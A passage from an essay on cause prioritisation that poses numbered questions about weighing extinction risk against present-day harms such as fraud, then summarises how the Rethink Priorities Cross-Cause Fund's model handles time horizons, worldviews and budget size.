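2. What is the horizon for each loss? At Jones's value of life, w is about 12 for a period of ten years, so the catastrophe programme gets everything. It gets 77 units if the spending would reduce present-day harms for 40 years instead of ten. A very long future doesn't settle the matter either, because present-day harms might also become permanent, for example through institutions that nobody can later change. If more than about 14% of the present-day loss did so, the present-harm programme would get something however long the future lasted.
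3. Whose losses count, and with what weight? In Jones's model, valuing one future generation triples the weight on extinction, which would add 27 units to the catastrophe programme here. Counting the losses of poor fraud victims three times over would take the same 27 units away.
4. How much of each loss can the next unit of money remove? An answer needs evidence about the projects, including what other funders already pay for.
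5. Do the two risks affect each other? Someone who claims that audits or fraud prevention also reduce extinction risk should say roughly what share of that risk they mean. Below about 12%, the claim wouldn't change a ruin-minimizing budget in this example.

Rethink Priorities has published its answers to several of these questions for its fund, which divides donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. According to *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund's model weights effects in six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and combines 14 worldviews, some of which give the far future no weight. The recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million and allows for diminishing returns. In reply to a reader, the organisation confirmed that giving any weight to effects beyond 500 years can change the allocation substantially.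 The model does not yet cover the fifth question because it leaves out the indirect effects of one programme on another, which Rethink Priorities plans to add later in 2026.
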